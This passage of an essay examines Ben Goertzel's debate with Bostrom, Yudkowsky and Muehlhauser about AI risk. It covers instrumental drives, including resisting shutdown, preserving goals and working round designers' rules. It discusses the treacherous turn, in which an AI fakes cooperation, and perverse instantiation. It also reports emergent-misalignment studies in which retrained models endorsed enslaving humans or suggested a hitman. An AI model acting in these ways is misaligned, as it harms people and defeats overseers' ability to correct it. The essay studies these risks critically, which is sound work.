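The argument would work equally well for a robot that wanted to paint fences. Bostrom gives much the same reasons but says more about the exceptions. He thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive, because a program that can copy itself need not preserve any one copy. It might even change a goal on purpose, for instance to convince others that it will honour a bargain.

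A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour either. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them and then keeps recounting them with better equipment, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Unless checking has a downside the agent cares about, or the agent has something better to do, it has no reason to stop acquiring equipment.

Goertzel's first answer was that Omohundro's arguments were "mainly evolutionary". In the 2011 essay, he said that they applied to an AI competing for survival against others of roughly equal power, and so not to a Nanny with no equals. This is a misreading, because switching off the chess robot would stop it from playing chess even if it were the only robot in the world. A lone Nanny would likewise have a reason to resist an early shutdown, though its other goals could outweigh that reason.

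Omohundro discusses evolution mainly as a contrast. He says that competition in nature and in markets removes only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI examining its own design could look for every possible weakness. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives round in circles. That person wastes time and energy even if nobody is trying to take advantage of them.

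In an April 2012 exchange, Muehlhauser told Goertzel that the argument had never needed a population of competing AIs. Goertzel then accepted that some means would help with a wide range of goals, but he denied that many agents would therefore pursue them, because that step seemed to him to assume something like natural selection. Muehlhauser replied that planning is enough, since an agent that works out how to reach its goals will find the useful means. If its designers add rules against using them, he argued, it will have a reason to find a way round the rules.

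Muehlhauser's reply seems right for any agent that plans towards a goal. Goertzel could still doubt that a superintelligence would be that sort of agent, and he did. He preferred the idea of open-ended intelligence, which grows without a goal given in advance. He compared people who describe superhuman minds as optimizers to a dog that thinks of a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would miss most of what people do, but it would be right that people want food. People therefore want land to grow it on, and this has affected wolves more than any other human motive.

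Goertzel also complained that the thesis was too vague to argue with. In the 2014 book, Bostrom expects "a broad spectrum" of intelligent agents to pursue these means, and Goertzel asks whether that is 90% of them, 10% or 0.01%. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the 2012 paper. The paper's formal statement of the thesis refers to "many" intelligent agents, but Bostrom introduces it with the much stronger phrase "almost any". His reasons do give a rough idea of which agents the thesis covers: those that have goals extending some way into the future and can affect the outcome. An AI that wanted only to finish today's crossword would have much less reason to plan for next year. Bostrom does not estimate how many future AIs would have such short-term goals.

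In 2015 Goertzel added an argument about competition. Suppose two powerful AGIs are rivals. System A is willing to build any successor it can think of, while System B will build only successors that keep its identity or utility function. A has more designs to choose from, so its descendants should win. If so, the most powerful minds would have little attachment to themselves or to a fixed goal, and Omohundro and Bostrom would be wrong to expect every AGI to preserve its identity and its goals.

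A does have an advantage, since the best of a wider choice of designs is at least as powerful as the best of a narrower one. But a system that always builds the most powerful successor it can is behaving as if power were its goal, and its descendants would have to do the same to keep winning, so at least one goal would survive.

The argument also gives people no reason to feel safer. If B's fixed goal is to look after people, it loses because it refuses to build a stronger successor that does not care about them. Goertzel asked why a universe of unattached minds would be hostile to traditional humans, but such minds would not need to be hostile to endanger people. The contest rewards only power, and a system that left land and energy to people would have less to compete with.

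Goertzel did not expect a simple contest between AGIs, and took this as another reason to doubt that the drives are universal. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a contest, so the lack of one would not refute it. Goertzel also thought that the abundance created by advanced nanotechnology would change the motives of any mind able to use the technology. Bostrom had already considered whether a superintelligence without rivals might be content with modest resources. He thought it would not, because it could always use more computers to plan with, more backups and stronger defences, and these would keep getting easier to obtain. He was less sure about a superintelligence that might have rivals, and conceded that strategy could complicate its reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

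### Random minds

Both theses could be true and the first superintelligence might still care about people. Goertzel thought that the Singularity Institute had tried to show otherwise with a bad argument. IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, carried his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea". He had not found a clear argument anywhere that AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably end humanity, so he assembled one from four claims that supporters of the idea tended to make:

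1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers had proved it Friendly, an AGI that did this would probably not respect people's right to exist.

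Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. At the time he listed Bostrom among the thinkers who knew the Institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he described *Superintelligence* as a more rigorous and sober presentation of the same idea, but said its arguments were no stronger.

The claim about random minds particularly annoyed Goertzel. By his account in the first dialogue, Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture in 2010 to a class he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University, and told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from "mind space" had effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on arguing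 that even a small risk called for great care. Muehlhauser acknowledged in the dialogue that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction.

Goertzel was right about random minds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that only one possible mind in 100,000 cares about people. If developers drew a mind at random, the chance of getting an indifferent one would be 99.999%. But developers would be aiming for a mind that cares. If their failures land at random, the chance of an indifferent AI is about 10% when they succeed 90% of the time, and about 70% when they succeed 30% of the time. If their failures tend to land close to the target, where perhaps half of the minds care, the 70% falls to 35%. The share of caring minds among all possible minds is the same throughout, but the chance of indifference changes with how often developers miss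 and by how much.

Yudkowsky's side has a better argument about training that misses its intended goal than about random minds. *Practically a Book Review*, a post about his views on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives the example of a chess AI that learns from rewards. Its trainers want it to learn to win, but they have "no idea whatsoever what it's learning". It might learn to make people want to press the reward button, by playing well while it is weak and threatening them once it is strong. Or it might learn to like boards with more white pieces than black, and eventually turn the whole world into chessboards and white pieces.

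That last possibility bears on Goertzel's view that it is absurd to think a superintelligence would organize itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips. The AI in the chess story picks up the white pieces as a goal during training, without anyone having to choose that goal or an intelligent mind having to arrive at it by reflection. While the AI is weak, its behaviour looks like good chess. Goertzel could answer that a mind in contact with the world would outgrow such a goal. The chess story is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often training goes wrong in this way or whether experience would correct it.

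Goertzel's own plan for making an AGI that cares about people was to give it a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society. That seems much more likely to work than choosing a mind at random. But he accepted that an AGI free to rewrite itself would probably abandon its original goals, so one that started out caring about people could later stop. Suppose again that developers succeed 90% of the time, but that a third of the AGIs they get right later become indifferent. The chance of an indifferent AI then rises from 10% to 40%.

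Goertzel suggested that even an indifferent AI might do no harm, because it might go somewhere people cannot detect and leave them alone. The reasoning about resources counts against this, because an AI could go elsewhere and still use the Earth. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might be a threat to such a machine and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

Goertzel concluded that this uncertainty did not justify a high probability of disaster. It does not justify a low one either, and his own estimate, that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high", rested on intuition. At the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, he acknowledged that reason was far weaker than intuition on both sides. He could fully argue only that his own OpenCog system might plausibly reach human-level intelligence, and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

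## Teaching human values to AI, and who should build it

Goertzel's hope that people could raise a benevolent AGI depends on what Bostrom calls value loading, which means getting human values into an AI so that it acts on them. Bostrom thought the obvious method, writing down what people want and making that the machine's goal, would go badly wrong.

### Goals that say too little

In his 2015 reply, Goertzel quotes a series of Bostrom's examples in which each rewording of an AI's goal prevents one disaster but allows another. An AI whose final goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into constant smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying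 the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its designers' intent.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that "value is fragile". Human values are complicated, and a short phrase such as "make us happy" has its usual meaning only for listeners who share the culture it comes from. A person asked to cheer up a friend knows without being told that brain surgery isn't an option. If an AI had only the phrase, its designers would have to add that exception and all the others, and missing one might ruin the result.

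Goertzel agreed that short summaries of human values fail, but he thought this ruled out only some simple ways of building AI. The examples involve a machine with an explicit utility function, so the machine gives no weight to anything the function leaves out. Another kind of AI might absorb people's values by living and working with them, without anyone having to write those values down. He conceded that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

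Goertzel was less accurate when he said that his opponents see intelligent systems as reward-maximizers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from their side of the debate, sets aside agents whose only goal is to maximize expected reward, because such an agent might hijack its own reward signal. It focuses instead on utility functions that score states of the world. His objection applies to those too, so the mistake barely weakens his argument.

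An AI that learns values from people still needs some way to tell what their values are. If a smoker keeps trying to quit, an AI that learned from what he buys would conclude that he wants to smoke, while one that learned from what he says he wants would conclude that he wants to quit. Kaj Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the standard concept of preference is not good enough for this purpose, and that the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values makes it harder to design AIs meant to learn them.

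Goertzel answers that parents manage without a definition. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", citing his own three adult children. Shapira asked how much of the compassion was there from the start. Goertzel agreed that children have a built-in capacity for it, which a loving upbringing brings out, and said that designers would have to give an AGI something equivalent. This concession moves part of the problem back to the designers, who must build a mind that responds to kindness as a child does.

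### Goals as scaffolding

Goertzel also rejected the idea that a mind's goals should stay fixed. He drew on *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015), which criticizes a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes an agent, an environment separate from it, and a goal that determines which outcomes are better. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a goal is itself a problem to solve, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when a system works out which problems it has. A "universal goal" covering every possible aim would not help, because any action that served some of those aims would hinder others.

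They therefore ask what it means to become intelligent. On their account, a system organizes itself gradually, forming its goals and its boundary with the world along the way. They call this process open-ended intelligence because no goal given in advance directs it. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, who at first says nothing clearly and has no definition of clarity to aim at.

Goertzel took from this the idea that an AGI's first goals are scaffolding. They help a young system get started, and it revises or abandons them as it grows. He compared this to child development, in which children get better at pursuing their old interests but also become interested in fundamentally different things. According to an account on the IEET site, OpenCog's explicit goals point its activity in a general direction but do not control it the way a set temperature controls a thermostat.

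Goertzel accepted that a mind that revises its goals may drop the ones that protect people. In 2015 he proposed building AGIs that are "intrinsically cooperative", since a cooperative system would stay open to feedback and be less likely to develop a grotesque interpretation of its original goals. He also wanted people to become more intelligent alongside the machines and merge with them, so that the new minds would not be strangers. He accepted that this route offered no guarantees, and added that "there never have been any guarantees". But an AGI that can rewrite its goals can presumably rewrite its cooperative temperament too. Children usually go on caring about their families after they lose interest in their toys, but this may not carry over to AGIs, because children cannot edit their own brains.

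By 2026 he was more hopeful about stability. He told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had no such proof for a system barely at the human level, which is less able to model itself. This gap is serious because an AGI would have to pass through that stage with its values intact before the argument could apply to it.

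Open-ended intelligence also reintroduces self-preservation, one of the motives Goertzel had doubted advanced AGIs would share. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he roughly paraphrases open-ended intelligence as the ability to keep a system existing as an individual while letting it become something beyond its present self. This implies that growing minds try to survive, and if they do, Bostrom was right about at least one of their motives.

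### The two theses

Goertzel tried to turn his hopes about upbringing into something closer to a theory. He started from an argument by Richard Loosemore, which he describes in a 2015 essay that IEET carried. Suppose an AI can stack blocks on request, write a sonnet, and explain why changing "a summer's day" to "a spring day" would spoil the metre. If it were told to maximize human happiness and put everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be ignoring much of what it knew about what people mean. Loosemore argued that a machine with this fault would show it everywhere. It might turn off the lights when asked for a sonnet, so it would fail its tests long before it became dangerous.

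Loosemore's argument is a good reason to expect a capable AI to understand its instructions, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about them. A con artist understands very well what his victims want. An AI could likewise know that its testers would hate the dopamine drip, and write them a good sonnet because pleasing them served some other goal.

Goertzel did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning either, and proposed a claim he found easier to justify. His Value Learning Thesis concerns an AI system whose intelligence rises from below human level to human level. According to the thesis, the system will very probably come to genuinely act on human values if people teach it those values consistently and thoroughly through real interactions, and if it has little computing power beyond what their requests require.

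Goertzel's reason is that having human values is easier than faking them. Lies soon become complicated to keep up, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. Yudkowsky treats the complexity of human values as a danger, but Goertzel thought it helped by making pretence harder. Pretence may be easier than he supposed. An AI has to work out what a decent person would do whether it is acting decently or faking decency. To fake it, the AI also has to notice when it could get away with something else, which may not take much more effort. The condition about computing power would also stop holding as soon as somebody gave the system more hardware than it needed.

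Bostrom's worst case is what he calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI fakes cooperation while it is weak and turns against people without warning once it is strong enough. Goertzel replied in 2015 that nobody could rule this out but that there was no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AIs below the human level to find the conditions that produce it. Studies of current models have found that a model can behave well in ordinary use but badly in particular circumstances.

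The Value Evolution Thesis starts where the first one ends. It assumes an AGI that really has human values and improves itself cautiously, studying each change beforehand and reversing those that turn out badly. The AGI must also accept that a mind depends on its patterns of activity rather than on the material it runs on. According to the thesis, the range of minds likely to result would be much the same as if a population of people with the same values upgraded their own brains with the same caution.

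Goertzel expected both processes to lead to values radically different from today's. Each step might look acceptable from the one before, but the people who started would find the final result bizarre or outrageous. This did not trouble him, because human values have changed a great deal since the Stone Age and would keep changing without AGI. He called this an unusual kind of friendliness, but the only kind people could sensibly ask for.

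Even if the thesis is true, ordinary people might not be safe. It implies only that machines would treat unmodified humans about as well as humanity's enhanced descendants would, and nobody knows how well that would be. People who upgraded their brains for centuries might lose interest in those who had not, and an AGI that followed the same path would then lose interest too.

Goertzel admitted in the essay that both theses were vague and, by rigorous standards, "only very weakly justified". In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he still calls them far from proven but says they are more solid than Bostrom's two theses and more relevant to the future of AGI.

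### What current models have learned

Large language models offer a partial test of whether AI can be taught human values. They learn from huge amounts of human text, and their developers then train them further, partly on people's judgements of their answers. In October 2025, Goertzel responded to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He does not think that such models will become AGI, but he wrote that people's ability to influence their behaviour through training "hints that value learning is tractable".

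Training can also influence behaviour in ways nobody intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On a selected set of test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

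Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The assistant seemed to be deceiving the user only when the user had not asked for insecure code, so the researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

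Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, which led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley's team also found it in a model trained on number sequences with a high share of numbers such as 666. They found it too in a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had learned from text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave well, so the later training cannot be the cause.

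In another follow-up, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it generate number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. This complicates any plan that relies on careful teaching, because a teacher who inspected those sequences would have seen nothing wrong with them.

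These results suggest that "reasonable consistency" may be a demanding standard, since a few thousand bad examples in one narrow subject were enough to make the models misbehave in many others. They do not refute the Value Learning Thesis, which requires consistent teaching, because the experimenters taught their models badly on purpose. The models are also not built the way Goertzel thinks an AGI should be. However, the results weaken his reply to Bostrom about perverse instantiation. The misbehaviour was diffuse and did not seem to serve any goal, so a model can go wrong without a utility function to misinterpret.

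The experiments also show that a model can understand what is harmful and still do it. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could still recognise harm, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

Goertzel has encountered milder problems in his own work. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code while talking to a user, sometimes misunderstands what the user wants and does something else, and occasionally disables itself. His team responded by having it test changes on a copy first. He described these problems as alignment failures in a system too weak to be dangerous. The team had not yet added the compassionate goals it was designing, he said, so his remedy remains untested.

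### Who should build it

If teaching values is this delicate, it matters who does it. In passages Goertzel quotes, Bostrom says that an international project to develop safe superintelligence would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise" rather than an open academic collaboration. Its scientists might have to live in physical isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside world. All of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations and have a say in its aims, even if only one scientist did the work. Bostrom thought solving the control problem might depend more on extreme intellectual ability than on trial and error, which would favour a small group.

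Goertzel called this attitude "Friendly AI vanguardism" and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who described it as "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the chosen few. Bostrom's proposal partly answers this objection by separating those who set the aims from those who do the research, but the sponsors would have to trust a laboratory whose work they could hardly observe. Goertzel also doubted that governments could run such a project, since they already struggle to control nuclear weapons, even though these need rare materials and have few commercial uses. The same doubt applies to his own AI Nanny proposal.

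Goertzel preferred open-source development, in which anyone can read, use and change the code. He and Pitt argued in 2012 that outsiders would find flaws that a closed team missed, and that secrecy offers poor protection because a member can defect or somebody can take over the group by force. They conceded that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. But they argued that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members have the skill to turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how far this lack of skill would protect people, and that neither open nor closed development would solve every problem.

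Goertzel also hoped that open development would produce many AGIs that kept one another in balance. Shapira asked what would happen if all of them were selfish. Goertzel replied that they would care about people if their designers did the job properly, but accepted that a network of AGIs could be malevolent too. Openness therefore cannot replace value loading, and might make it harder, since every group with a copy would have to get the values right.

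Goertzel has a large personal stake in who builds AGI. He leads SingularityNET, which is building a decentralized network for running AGI, and is launching OpenBGI, an open-source venture with for-profit and non-profit arms. The network's cryptocurrency, ASI, had a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate, and he expects paying users of OpenBGI's systems to create demand for it. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, he said yes, because he thinks he can reach AGI before the big companies and would still get there first. He preferred openness well before the token existed, but he now stands to gain a great deal if others come to share that preference.

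In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, are some months behind the best closed ones. Goertzel's argument about outside scrutiny applies only partly to open-weight models. Nobody can find a flaw in a trained network by reading it like ordinary code, though outsiders can experiment on it, as Betley and colleagues did with Qwen. The argument that malicious groups lack skill is also weaker for these models than for the open-source projects of 2012, because a group can download a finished model without knowing how to build one.
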